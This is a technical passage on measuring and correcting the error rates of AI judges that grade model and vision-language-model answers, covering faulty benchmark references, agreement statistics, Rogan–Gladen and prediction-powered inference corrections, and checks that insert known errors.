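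Questions about absent things are another borderline case. Of the benchmark's questions that begin "how many", 14 had the reference 0 for something that was not there, while 56 had "Not answerable", including some of almost the same form. A model that always answered "none" or always declined would lose marks on one of the two groups. Zhang's rule is to accept "none" if the place named in the question exists and can be shown to lack the thing, such as a street photograph without a bicycle. If the place is missing, such as a page beyond the end of the document, "Not answerable" remains the only correct answer. This rule changed 14 of the 208 "Not answerable" references.

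If the reference and the model's answer are both wrong, the annotator following the sequence attributes the rejection to the model and notes the faulty reference separately so that someone can fix it.

### Why wrong references need their own count

The reference answer is 60.3%, but the correct answer is −60.3%. A text-only judge that follows its instructions therefore has to reject the correct answer and accept the incorrect one, and a more careful judge would make both mistakes more consistently.

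Suppose that, of the 27 correct answers among the 100 re-graded rejections, the judge misapplied a sound reference in 16 cases and the reference was faulty in 11. Scaled up to all 234 rejections, that is about 37 judge errors and 26 reference errors. Replacing the judge could recover at most the 37. Any judge that followed the references would still wrongly reject the other 26, and the same references would affect every other model tested on those questions.

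POPE isolates the effect of reference errors almost completely, because grading a yes or no answer requires hardly any judgement. Neuhaus and Hein had two people relabel its 500 images by consensus. They found that 9.3% of the "yes" references were wrong and 13.8% were ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% of the "no" references. Typical mistakes were a scooter labelled as a motorcycle and a person in the background the original annotators had missed.

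They then corrected the wrong references, removed the ambiguous questions and rescored 17 models. On F1, a score that penalizes both false "yes" answers and missed objects, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth and InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. On the part of POPE that asks about randomly chosen absent objects, InternVL2.5-26B's false "yes" answers rose from 60 to 111. Under the old references, many of these answers had counted as correct, so wrong references also cause wrong answers to be accepted.

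Other audits of POPE found the same kinds of problem. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) corrected labels such as a plate marked as a bowl, and dropped questions that people could not settle, such as whether a table with only a bag on it is a dining table. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) estimates that nearly one POPE question in ten has a wrong or ambiguous label. Neuhaus and Hein's figures work out to about 15%, possibly because they called more cases ambiguous.

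Longer references can fail in more ways. Zhang changed 106 of MMLongBench-Doc's 1,082 entries. In 58, the reference was wrong or incomplete, or misstated whether the document contained an answer. In 38, the question was ambiguous or defective. The remaining 10 belonged to a document that the benchmark had shipped under the wrong filename. Zhang mostly examined questions that one system had answered confidently and scored zero on, so these numbers do not give the benchmark's overall error rate.

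Faulty references are much more common among failures than among questions in general, because a wrong reference turns correct answers into failures. Guo measured this on ImageNet, a standard set of images for classification. Overall, 11.1% of its labels were wrong, but among the images that all 66 classifiers in the test had "failed", 61% were. An auditor who finds many bad references among rejected answers therefore cannot assume the same rate for the whole benchmark. (Such shared failures also help to locate suspect references cheaply.)

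In *Discriminative, Faithful, and Efficient VLM Evaluations*, DatologyAI (2026) cleaned 33 VLM datasets for its DatBench suite. It took the questions that all of its 27 small models (1 to 10 billion parameters) had answered incorrectly. GPT-5.2, given the reference answer, then flagged those that were ambiguous, wrongly labelled or based on an image with too little resolution.

This removed 42.07% of the questions on spatial reasoning, mainly because of resolution. It also removed 24.3% of MMMU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions, and 17.2% of ChartQAPro. It removed fewer than 1% of the questions on locating objects and on general image understanding.

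These are discard rates, not measured error rates, because an AI model made the decisions and the team deliberately discarded doubtful questions. On the other hand, the procedure could not detect a wrong reference that at least one model had matched. In *MMGist* (2026), several AI models sort suspect questions into reference errors, ambiguous questions, scoring risks and sound questions, and human experts then review those flagged as faulty. The experts confirmed 1,569 questions for removal.

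### How the causes divide in practice

The mix of causes depends partly on the grader. The physics audit by Ansari and colleagues found a grader or benchmark error in 148 of 152 cases from three benchmarks, and attributed the other four to the model alone. Grader errors were the most common cause on the two benchmarks with rule-based graders. One of these graders gave no credit for a rope tension of P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as (√6/18)P, which is the same quantity.

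On the third benchmark, where an AI judge assisted the program, 18 of 22 cases came from faulty questions or references and three from the grader. With a better grader, the benchmark's own faults may therefore be the main problem. The 148 cases cannot all be counted as correct answers, because the physicists did not assess the model's answer when the question or reference was faulty. They also examined only problems on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong.

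Duan and colleagues separated the causes of disagreement in tests that alter an image, a text or both. Their method, VLTest, records a candidate failure when the model's output no longer matches the reference. But the alteration may have changed the correct answer, for instance by rewording a statement about how many objects there are. A VLM judge therefore checks whether the reference is still correct, without seeing the output, and checks the output in a separate call.

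These checks removed 18.3% of 148,314 candidate failures. In 14.8% of all candidates, the expected answer had changed, and in 2.1% the input was invalid or the judge abstained. The other 1.4% were correct outputs that the reference answers did not include. When people reviewed a sample of the remaining failures, they agreed that 88.8% to 94.6% were failures, depending on the task and type of failure.

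Only one of the three tasks was question answering. The other two were judging whether a caption matched an image and whether a statement about two images was true. On question answering alone, 12.1% of candidates had a changed answer and 3.2% were correct answers worded differently from the reference. The 3.2% is closer to what happens on an ordinary benchmark, where nobody alters the questions after writing the references.

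In *ManiTaskGen*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a robotics task in which an AI agent rearranged objects in a simulated room to meet a loosely worded goal, such as tidying a table. People and a VLM judged the result from images taken before and after, and their judgments differed on 22.7% of episodes. On a second inspection, 47.1% of the disagreements were VLM errors and the rest were "ambiguous but acceptable".

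These percentages fit 68 disagreements in 300 episodes, 32 of them VLM errors. The VLM was clearly wrong in about 11% of all episodes, about half the raw disagreement rate. Comparing success rates would hide most of the disagreement, since the rates based on the VLM's grades were only 4 to 5 points higher than those based on people's grades for each of the three agents. On the reconstructed counts, the VLM passed 41 episodes that people had failed and failed 27 that people had passed, so most of the disagreements cancelled out.

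Human raters sometimes agree with the AI judges rather than the reference. In *VisionQ*, the reference was the output that the source paper's authors claimed was best, usually their own method's. The two raters chose the same output on 62 questions, and on 15 of these their choice differed from the reference. On ten questions, none of the 21 AI judges chose the reference. The human study included six of these ten, and at least one rater agreed with the judges on four of the six. These multiple-choice questions ask about visual quality, on which opinions can reasonably differ, so references for factual questions should be more reliable.

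### What agreement statistics measure

Papers usually report percent agreement, which is 90.6% in the running example, or Cohen's kappa. Some verdicts would match by chance, because the annotators and the judge both accept most answers. Kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the two kept their acceptance rates but graded independently. The annotators accept 80% of answers and the judge accepts 76.6%, so

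pₑ = 0.8 × 0.766 + 0.2 × 0.234 = 0.660

κ = (0.906 − 0.660) / (1 − 0.660) = 0.72.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Neither percent agreement nor kappa gives the grader's share of reported errors, because both treat wrong rejections and wrong acceptances alike. The judge made 64 wrong rejections and 30 wrong acceptances. If those two counts were swapped and the 736 correct acceptances and 170 correct rejections stayed the same, agreement would still be 90.6% and kappa still 0.72. But 30 of the judge's 200 rejections would be wrong, so the grader's share would be 15% instead of 27%.

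Kappa also depends on the model being graded. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the example judge would have a kappa of only 0.47 on a model with a true accuracy of 95%. Both statistics must be calculated with the sampling weights, because without them agreement in the audit sample is only 84.5%.

Agreement between the annotators themselves is more useful here, since a low value suggests that the rules are unclear or the questions hard to decide. It should be calculated from the labels as they were before anyone resolved the disagreements. The two raters in *VisionQ* had a kappa of 0.59 on the questions where both made a choice. Duan and colleagues used a related measure, Krippendorff's alpha, and report 0.82 for the expected answer and 0.88 for the output. In a separate study of 100 robot episodes by Dai and colleagues, three annotators reached 0.851 on Fleiss' kappa, a version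 for more than two people.

Labellers can agree closely and still make the same mistakes. In the study by Mañas and colleagues, some answers that at least four of five people accepted were wrong.

### How errors in the human labels bias the result

Even a few random labelling errors can distort an audit. Let a be the share of incorrect answers that annotators mark correct, and b the share of correct answers that they mark incorrect. If a share s of a group is truly correct, the annotators will on average report

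s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a.

Suppose annotators mislabel 5% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. Of the answers the grader rejected, 27% are correct and the annotators report 29%. Of the answers it accepted, 96% are correct and they report 91%, so the share of wrong acceptances appears to be 8.6% instead of 4%. The labelling errors don't cancel in the accepted group because it contains far more correct answers than incorrect ones.

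The estimated true accuracy falls from 79.9% to 76.9%. The judge's estimated specificity falls from 85% to 72%, although the judge has not changed. More labels would not help because they would contain the same errors. For a good judge, it is therefore particularly important that the expert check every accepted answer that an annotator marks incorrect and a random sample of the others.

Annotators who know the judge's verdict may make errors in its favour. If they accept a third of its mistakes, they will find 18 correct answers among the 100 rejections instead of 27. The higher agreement will make the judge look more accurate in the audit than it is.

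To measure annotators' errors, an evaluator can mix in control answers whose correctness is already known. The controls give estimates of a and b, and solving the formula for s corrects the reported share:

s = (reported share − a) / (1 − a − b).

Guo corrected for such errors when auditing part of ImageNet-Hard, a benchmark of images that an AI model had failed to classify. The annotator had accepted 29% of the wrong labels among the controls. Correcting for this raised the estimated share of wrong labels from 41% to 57%. The correction assumes that annotators err at the same rate on the controls as on the sample, so the controls should be about as hard to judge as the real answers.

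## Correcting the score and stating its uncertainty

An evaluator who has re-graded 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers from a run can estimate the true accuracy by weighting the two groups, which gave 79.9% in the running example. Often the only human labels come from somewhere else, such as last month's run or another model's answers. These labels still show how often the judge accepts correct answers and rejects incorrect ones. If those rates hold for the new run, the evaluator can use them to correct its score, even though the labels do not show how many of the new answers are correct. Human-labelled answers used this way are called a calibration set.

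### Solving for the true accuracy

The reported score is p = (q0 + q1 − 1)θ + (1 − q0), and solving this for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Suppose the judge accepts 92 of the 100 correct answers in the calibration set and rejects 85 of the 100 incorrect ones. A model's expected score would then be 15% if all its answers were wrong and 92% if all were right, a range of 77 points. The reported score of 76.6% is 61.6 points above the bottom of that range, so the corrected score is 61.6/77, or 80%.

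The size of the correction depends on the raw score. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) uses GPT-5.4 to decide whether two reviews of a scientific paper make the same criticism, with an estimated sensitivity of 87.1% and specificity of 96.8%. At those rates, a raw figure of 5% becomes about 2%, while one of 20% stays at 20%. The paper reports both raw and corrected figures, so readers can see how much the correction changes them.

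### How uncertain the corrected score is

All three inputs are estimates. If n is the number of graded answers, and m1 and m0 are the numbers of correct and incorrect calibration answers, the variance of the corrected score is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)².

Lee and colleagues derive this with the delta method, which works out how far the result moves when each input moves a little. In the example, raising p by one point raises the corrected score by 1.3 points. Raising the estimated specificity by one point raises it by 0.26 points, and raising the estimated sensitivity by one point lowers it by 1.04. Each term in the brackets is the sampling variance of one input, multiplied by the square of its influence. (The common factor is outside the brackets.)

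| Source of uncertainty | Term | Value | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which 1,000 answers the judge graded | p(1 − p)/n | 0.000179 | 26% |
| Specificity, from 100 incorrect answers | (1 − θ)² q0(1 − q0)/m0 | 0.000051 | 7% |
| Sensitivity, from 100 correct answers | θ² q1(1 − q1)/m1 | 0.000471 | 67% |

An error in the sensitivity estimate matters most because it affects the 80% of answers that are correct. Dividing the sum by 0.77² gives a variance of 0.00118 and a standard error of 3.4 points. The corrected score is 80%, plus or minus 6.7 points.

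An evaluator who ignored the judge's errors would report 76.6% with an interval from 74.0% to 79.2%. That interval is less than half as wide as the corrected score's, and it does not contain the true accuracy. Grading more answers would narrow it further but leave it centered on the wrong value. For the corrected score, grading more answers could not reduce the margin below 5.8 points, because the uncertainty about the judge would remain.

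In this example, the correction barely makes the estimate more accurate. The raw score is 3.4 points too low on average, and its typical error is about 3.7 points once sampling noise is included. The corrected score doesn't have this bias, but its typical error is still 3.4 points. The evaluator mainly gains an interval that reflects the score's actual uncertainty.

### Small samples and the choice of calibration answers

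The simple formula fails if the judge makes no mistakes in the calibration set. If the judge accepted all 100 correct answers, the estimated sensitivity would be 100% with zero variance, so the formula would treat it as certain. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that adds one success and one failure to each calibration group, and about two of each to the graded answers, before calculating the rates. The adjustment also shifts the interval's centre slightly. In the running example, the adjusted interval runs from 73.8% to 87.9%.

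They tested it in simulations of a judge with 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity, using 1,000 graded answers and 200 calibration answers. They repeated the procedure 10,000 times at each of 21 true accuracies between 0% and 100%. The adjusted interval contained the true value close to 95% of the time at every accuracy. The interval around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the accuracy where the judge's two kinds of mistake cancel out.

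They also worked out how to divide a fixed number of calibration labels. For a fairly accurate judge, the interval is shortest when

m0/m1 ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)].

The error rates in this formula come from a small pilot, for instance ten correct and ten incorrect answers. In the example, the ratio is 0.42, so 200 labels divide into 141 for correct answers and 59 for incorrect ones. This allocation reduces the margin from 6.7 to 6.2 points.

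Nobody knows which answers are correct before people label them, so when 80% are correct, finding 100 incorrect ones takes about 500 labels. Looking for them among the judge's rejections would be quicker, but it would inflate the estimated specificity. Labeling 200 random answers of the same kind is simpler. About 160 will be correct and 40 incorrect, and the margin is again 6.2 points.

Lee and colleagues used real data from Chatbot Arena to estimate how often people preferred each of six models to its opponents. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random tenth of the human-labelled comparisons for calibration. Across 100 random splits, the 95% intervals contained the true win rate 95–99% of the time, depending on the model. The intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate most competing models. Predicting people's preferences is harder than comparing a short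 answer with a reference, so a good reference-based judge should give narrower intervals from the same number of labels.

The method extends to graders with more than two marks. Instead of two error rates, the evaluator estimates how often the judge gives each wrong mark to answers that deserve a particular mark. In a simulation with six marks and 1,000 items, 250 items deserved a "weak accept". The judge gave that mark to 312 items on average, and the correction reduced this to 265. However, the standard error rose from 2.4 to 11.8 items, because the evaluator had to estimate many more error rates from 200 labels.

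### The grader's share of reported errors

Putting the same estimates into θ(1 − q1)/(1 − p) again gives a grader's share of 27%. This figure is far less certain than the corrected accuracy because it depends on the judge's rate of rejecting correct answers, which the evaluator estimated from only eight rejections. Seven rejections would have given a share of 24%, and nine 31%. The delta method puts the margin at about 21 points, for an interval from 7% to 48%. Re-grading 100 rejected answers from the run gives a narrower interval, from 19% to 36%, so sampling the rejected answers directly is better when the grader's share is the main quantity of interest.

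### Correcting with a random part of the same run

If people label a random part of the run itself, the evaluator doesn't need the judge's error rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), a method from 2023, starts with the judge's score and removes the average difference between the judge and the human labels:

θ = p − (share of labelled answers the judge accepts − share people accept).

Suppose people label 200 of the 1,000 answers and accept 80.0% of them, while the judge accepts 76.6% of the same 200. The judge was 3.4 points too strict, so the evaluator adds 3.4 points to the judge's score on the other 800. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that this method uses information from predictions without treating them as the truth. A poor judge widens the interval but does not bias the estimate.

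The interval can even become wider than one based on the human labels alone. To prevent this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight λ:

θ = share people accept + λ × (judge's score on unlabelled answers − judge's score on labelled answers).

Setting λ = 0 ignores the judge's grades, and setting λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. The evaluator chooses the λ that minimizes the variance. In the example, that λ is about 0.55.

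Chen and colleagues prove that when labels and verdicts are yes or no, no standard estimator is more precise in large samples than this tuned version. Ordinary PPI is less precise, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise still unless the judge is perfect. Two other methods match the tuned version's precision. One is maximum likelihood, which estimates the true accuracy and the judge's error rates as the values that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable.

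The other, the efficient influence function estimator, reduces to simple arithmetic for yes/no verdicts. The evaluator splits the labelled answers into those the judge accepted and those it rejected, then finds the share of each group that people accept. The corrected score is the average of the two shares, weighted by each group's size in the whole run. The calculation is the same as for an audit sampled by verdict, but here the labelled answers are a simple random sample.

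Chen and colleagues ran simulations with 2,000 items, 1%, 5% or 10% of them labelled by people. The tuned intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those of ordinary PPI. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

They also compared the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Each pair of models had 414 to 494 votes, a tenth of which served as labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for the three best methods, 35 to 44 for ordinary PPI, and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. Averaging the 41 to 49 labels alone would have given an ordinary 90% interval about 24 to 26 points wide. The judges were so weak here that even the best methods appear to have gained nothing from them.

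In theory, the tuned method does no worse than human labels alone, but this guarantee holds only in large samples. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that with few labels, noise in the estimated weight can cancel out the benefit of using the judge. The tuned method then beats human labels alone only if the correlation between the judge and people exceeds a threshold that depends on the number of labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal improvement with 100 to 500 human labels, because its judge's preferences correlated weakly with people's.

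### Which labels each method can use

The Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than PPI and related methods because it makes weaker assumptions about the calibration set. It assumes that the judge accepts the same share of correct answers, and the same share of incorrect answers, in the calibration set as in the new run, but the proportion of answers that are correct may differ. PPI and related methods require that proportion to be similar too.

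Suppose an evaluator calibrates the example judge on a set in which only half of the answers are correct. The judge accepts 53.5% of all the answers in the set, so it looks 3.5 points too lenient. PPI subtracts those 3.5 points from the reported 76.6% to give 73.1%, which is further from the true 80% than the raw score is. Weighting by verdict gives 67.9%. Rogan–Gladen still gives 80%, because the judge's sensitivity and specificity are unchanged. Lee and colleagues saw the same pattern in simulations that kept test-set accuracy at 50% and varied calibration-set accuracy from 25% to 75%.

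The correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on the calibration set as in the run, which is a strong assumption. Suppose the judge accepts 96% of correct answers when they are single words but only 80% when they are lists. If a quarter of the correct answers in the run are lists, its overall sensitivity is 92%. If lists make up half of the correct answers in the calibration set, the evaluator will estimate a sensitivity of 88% and correct the score to 84.4%, which is 4.4 points too high. The interval does not account for this error, and adding more calibration answers with the same mix would not remove it.

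Lee and colleagues suggest estimating the error rates separately for groups such as short and long responses, correcting each group's score, and then combining the results. This works if the groups capture what the judge's mistakes depend on and each has enough labels. Labelling a random sample of the new run avoids the problem, because the sample then has, on average, the same mix of answers as the full run.

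### When the correction breaks down

Dividing by q0 + q1 − 1 magnifies every error in the inputs. The divisor is 0.77 for the example judge, but it was about 0.06 for Qwen3-VL-2B in the tests by Cai and colleagues. With a divisor that small, a one-point change in the reported score would move the corrected score by about 17 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also warns that the correction becomes unstable when the divisor is small.

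Sampling noise can also produce an impossible result. If a model scored 94% and the judge's rates were as in the example, the corrected accuracy would be 102.6%. The usual remedy is to cap it at 100%, but a result well above 100% may also mean that the estimated sensitivity does not apply to this model's answers.

With few calibration labels, a correction can be too uncertain to support any conclusion. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) used a small set of labels to correct the difference between two experimental conditions. The correction reduced the automatic grader's estimate from 11.3 percentage points to 3.2, overshooting the 7.0 from the study's reference rater, itself a language model. The corrected estimate's interval included zero.

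No correction can recover the true score from a grader that accepts everything. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders in conversation. Its automatic gate reported no failures in 100 rounds, but human readers confirmed 23 defects in the same rounds. In the terms used here, the reported score was 100%. If the specificity is zero, as it was for these defects, the correction formula becomes 0/0. If the evaluator uses a higher specificity from an earlier batch, the formula gives 100% or more.

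The gate failed no rounds, even though the judge could detect problems. In a larger set of 220 rounds, the judge's free-text notes described a suspected bug in 125. These notes had no effect because the gate failed a round only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. An evaluator who sees a score of exactly 100% should check that the grader can reject anything, and then have people label a random sample.

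### Limiting the judge's error rates to plausible values

When human labels are scarce, one option is to restrict the error rates that the estimate may use. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* starts from maximum likelihood. An answer with a human label contributes the probability of its label and verdict together, such as θq1 for a correct answer that the judge accepted. An answer without a human label contributes only the probability of its verdict, p or 1 − p. The method chooses the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make all the observed labels and verdicts most probable.

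When there are few labels, this search can return implausible error rates. The constrained version keeps each rate within a 75% credible interval, a range that has a 75% probability of containing the rate, given the labelled answers and assuming all rates were equally likely beforehand. With the example's 100 correct and 100 incorrect calibration answers, the interval is about 88% to 94% for sensitivity and about 80% to 88% for specificity. The intervals widen when there are fewer labels.

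The restriction reduces the variance but can introduce bias, since a 75% interval misses the true rate fairly often. The researchers show mathematically that the bias from fixing the rates at slightly wrong values remains however many labels there are. But with few labels, the reduction in variance can outweigh the bias.

They tested the method on a classifier of toxic comments and on unsafe chatbot responses. It lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the best unconstrained methods. A version that groups answers by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce. The corresponding reductions in root mean squared error are about 5% and 16%. The theory covers fixed error rates but not intervals computed from the same labels as the estimate, so support for the full method comes from these experiments.

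### Does the judge save human labels?

People could instead score a random sample of the model's answers directly, without a judge. Lee and colleagues compare this with labelling the same number of random answers for a Rogan–Gladen correction, assuming an unlimited supply of judge verdicts. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed a threshold for the judge to help. The threshold is lowest, at about 85%, for a model with a true accuracy of 50%. It rises to 89% for a model with 80% accuracy and about 96% for one with 95%, because direct scoring is already precise when nearly all answers receive the same label.

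None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of comparisons.

Choi and colleagues made the broadest comparison, which includes a benchmark with images. They used eight models on each of two multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU-Pro, which is text-only, and MMMU-Pro, where questions come with images. Each model judged the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs of tested model and judge per benchmark. Altogether, the judges returned 413,562 usable verdicts on MMLU-Pro and 55,971 on MMMU-Pro. For each pair, the researchers calculated how many labels direct scoring needs for every label that calibration needs:

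ratio = θ(1 − θ)(q0 + q1 − 1)² / [θ√(q1(1 − q1)) + (1 − θ)√(q0(1 − q0))]².

The judge saves labels if the ratio is above 1, which was true for 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and none on MMMU-Pro. These ratios overstate the judge's benefit because the formula assumes unlimited verdicts, the best possible split of calibration labels, and no extra work to find correct and incorrect answers for calibration.

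High agreement did not guarantee a saving. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's MMLU-Pro answers correctly, but the ratio was only 0.25. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have been right 80.5% of the time. The best ratio, 1.45, came when GPT-5.5 judged the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B and got 89% of its verdicts right.

On MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 as a judge accepted 84.4% of correct answers but also 40.2% of incorrect ones, and 70.0% of its verdicts were right. Those figures imply that about 41% of the answers were correct. At that rate of correct answers, calibrating this judge would take about four times as many labels as scoring the answers directly.

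Judge verdicts also cost money, so even the six favourable pairs save money only if a human label costs more than a break-even price. That price ranged from $0.09 for the best pair to $21.55 for the pair closest to the boundary.

Sampling by stated confidence used labels better, although all eight models on MMMU-Pro were overconfident, one by an average of 59.6 points. With 200 labels, Choi and colleagues' typical error for GPT-5.5 on MMLU-Pro was about 2.5 points. Calibrating Claude Sonnet 5 with 200 labels would give a typical error of about 5.6 points, even with unlimited verdicts.

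They also describe a way to use a pilot sample without biasing the result. People label ten answers from each group, and the results determine how to divide the remaining labels. In the final estimate, the pilot answers count only for themselves, while the later sample stands for all the other answers in the group:

group accuracy = [correct pilot answers + (N − m) × share correct in the later sample] / N,

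where N is the size of the group and m the number of pilot answers.

The judges in this experiment saw the question, the options and the chosen answer, but no reference, so these negative results don't apply to every judge. A judge that compares a short answer with a reference can be much more accurate. If its sensitivity and specificity were both 98% and the model it graded were right 80% of the time, the ratio would be about 7.5. The multiple-choice format also leaves out the differences in wording that cause many grading mistakes on free-form answers.

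The result also depends on the estimator. Choi and colleagues assessed only the Rogan–Gladen correction, which uses human labels to measure the judge but not to measure the model directly. Tuned PPI uses them for both. Compared with direct scoring at the MMMU-Pro rates for GPT-5.5, tuned PPI would need up to 20% fewer labels, while the Rogan–Gladen correction would need four times as many.

There is a limit to the saving for tuned PPI as well. If direct scoring would need n* labels, then according to *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, the number can never fall below

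n* × (1 − ρ²),

where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and human labels. In the running example, ρ² is 0.53. To match 200 directly scored answers, people would have to label about 105 if the judge graded 1,000 answers, and at least 94 however many it graded. For a model with a true accuracy of 95% and the same judge, ρ² falls to 0.27, and the minimum rises to 146.

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) gives a more general limit. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no correction method can cut the number of human labels by more than half. The savings in the paper's experiments were even smaller. The limit is most relevant when a judge grades the newest models without reference answers. A judge with good reference answers can be more accurate than the model, and then the limit does not apply.

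### Two hundred labels, used in different ways

The table compares the main options for a run of 1,000 answers graded by the example judge, which has a sensitivity of 92% and a specificity of 85%. The margins are in percentage points at 95% confidence and apply to the model's accuracy on all similar questions.

| Use of the 200 labels | Model with 80% true accuracy | Model with 95% true accuracy |
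|---|---|---|
| Score 200 random answers, ignore the judge | ±5.5 | ±3.0 |
| Rogan–Gladen, 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers from elsewhere | ±6.7 | ±7.1 |
| Rogan–Gladen, 200 random answers from a similar run | ±6.2 | ±5.6 |
| Ordinary PPI, 200 random answers from the run | ±5.1 | ±4.5 |
| Tuned PPI, 200 random answers from the run | ±4.2 | ±2.7 |
| 100 accepted and 100 rejected answers from the run, weighted | ±4.0 | ±2.1 |

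In both columns, the Rogan–Gladen correction does worse than direct scoring, which ignores the judge, even though the correction uses 1,000 verdicts in addition to the labels. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect calibration answers, the correction would still do worse even if it had unlimited verdicts. With 200 randomly chosen calibration answers, it would beat direct scoring of the 80% model only after the judge had graded about 3,400 answers.

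Ordinary PPI helps with the weaker model but not with the stronger one. The judge disagrees with people on 8.4% of the stronger model's answers, but the model gets only 5% of its answers wrong. The differences between the judge's verdicts and the human labels therefore vary more than the labels themselves, so correcting for them adds noise. Tuned PPI avoids this by giving the judge's verdicts less weight.

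Sampling by verdict uses the same information as tuned PPI but lets the evaluator choose how many accepted and rejected answers to label. A random sample of 200 contains only about 47 rejected answers from the weaker model and 24 from the stronger one. Human labels vary most among rejected answers, so labelling 100 of them makes the estimate more precise. For the stronger model, the margin of 2.1 points is somewhat optimistic, because 100 accepted answers would contain fewer than one wrong acceptance on average. If the sample contains no wrong acceptances, the evaluator should use a Wilson interval for the accepted answers instead of assuming their error rate is zero.

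Every method in the table except Rogan–Gladen needs labels from the run itself, or from answers just like those in the run. If an evaluator already has a calibration set from earlier work and cannot pay for new labels, Rogan–Gladen gives a margin of 6.7 points without them. If people are going to label 200 answers anyway, they should draw those answers from the new run and sample by verdict.

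## Checks that need few or no new human labels

Labelling 200 answers for every run takes a lot of work, and much of it is wasted if the judge has a fault that a simple test would have exposed. Four checks that take little work can find such faults beforehand. An evaluator can insert known errors into good answers to see whether the judge catches them, grade the run again with another judge, grade it again with a simple program, or look for questions on which several models give the same answer but the reference differs. None of these checks measures sensitivity or specificity, so they cannot replace an audit.

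### Inserting known errors

An evaluator who turns a correct answer into a wrong one knows the right verdict without asking anyone. The procedure is short:

1. Collect answers that match the reference exactly.
2. Change one thing in each, such as a digit, a colour, "left" to "right" or an item in a list, and record the type of change.
3. Make a harmless change to another copy, such as reordering a list or putting the answer in a full sentence.
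4. Grade all the copies in mixed order, with the judge's usual prompt and settings.
5. Count the rejections for each type of change.

If the reference answer is bus number 415 and the judge accepts 416, the judge is wrong, and nobody needs to look at the image to confirm it. Passing this check is weaker evidence, because a judge that rejects all 50 altered numbers could still accept up to about 7% of such changes.

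In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) built FOCUS, a test set of this kind. It has more than 4,000 altered outputs and covers 40 kinds of alteration, including harmless edits. More than half of the outputs are generated images. The rest are text answers about images, 1,253 with an error and 473 with a harmless edit.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the original text answers and inserted the errors, such as changing strawberries to raspberries. People then reviewed every altered answer and kept only those whose errors were subtle but serious enough to deserve a lower score.

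Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B judged the answers. The table gives the range across these four VLMs for text answers. An error counts as undetected if the score stays the same, the judge fails to prefer the original, or a judge with a reference still gives the altered answer full marks.

| Judging format | Errors undetected | Harmless edits that did not affect the verdict |
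|---|---|---|
| Score one answer, plain prompt | 32–44% | 43–50% |
| Score one answer on several named qualities | 25–33% | 26–43% |
| Pick the better of two answers, plain prompt | 13–23% | 13–18% |
| Pick the better of two on several named qualities | 12–16% | 12–22% |
| Score one answer against a reference | 15–22% | 17–26% |

Judges with a reference marked down 78–85% of the errors, but also 74–83% of the harmless edits. The difference for each judge was only 2 to 5 percentage points, so most of the apparent detection came from marking down most answers that differed from the reference. Some of the harmless edits may have been borderline, but without them the test would not have revealed this problem.

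Khan and colleagues also sorted the errors by type and found that judges scoring one answer at a time had the most trouble with wrong objects, attributes and positions, and with misread context or cultural details. Judges caught these errors much more easily when they saw the original answer alongside the altered one.

Small changes in the test also affect how many errors judges miss. Apart from the inserted error, the altered answers used the same words as the reference. When the researchers paraphrased the references, the share of undetected errors rose from 15.1% to 18.8% for Gemini and from 21.8% to 23.1% for Qwen. Judges sometimes described an error in their written justification without lowering the score, so the justifications are worth reading when an error goes undetected.

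A model asked to insert an error into a response may also fail to do so, or may add one that wasn't intended. In *VIABLE*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested judges on responses meant to help blind and low-vision people, such as walking directions based on a video. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to insert one or two of 12 kinds of failure into good responses. Two of the researchers checked 200 of the altered responses. The intended failure was present in 94.8%, and 6.8% contained an unintended failure. The two researchers agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.849.

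Missing errors make a judge look worse than it is. Suppose the judge in the running example catches 85% of the errors that are really there and rejects 8% of good answers. If 5.2% of the altered answers contain no error, it will appear to catch

0.948 × 0.85 + 0.052 × 0.08 = 81%.

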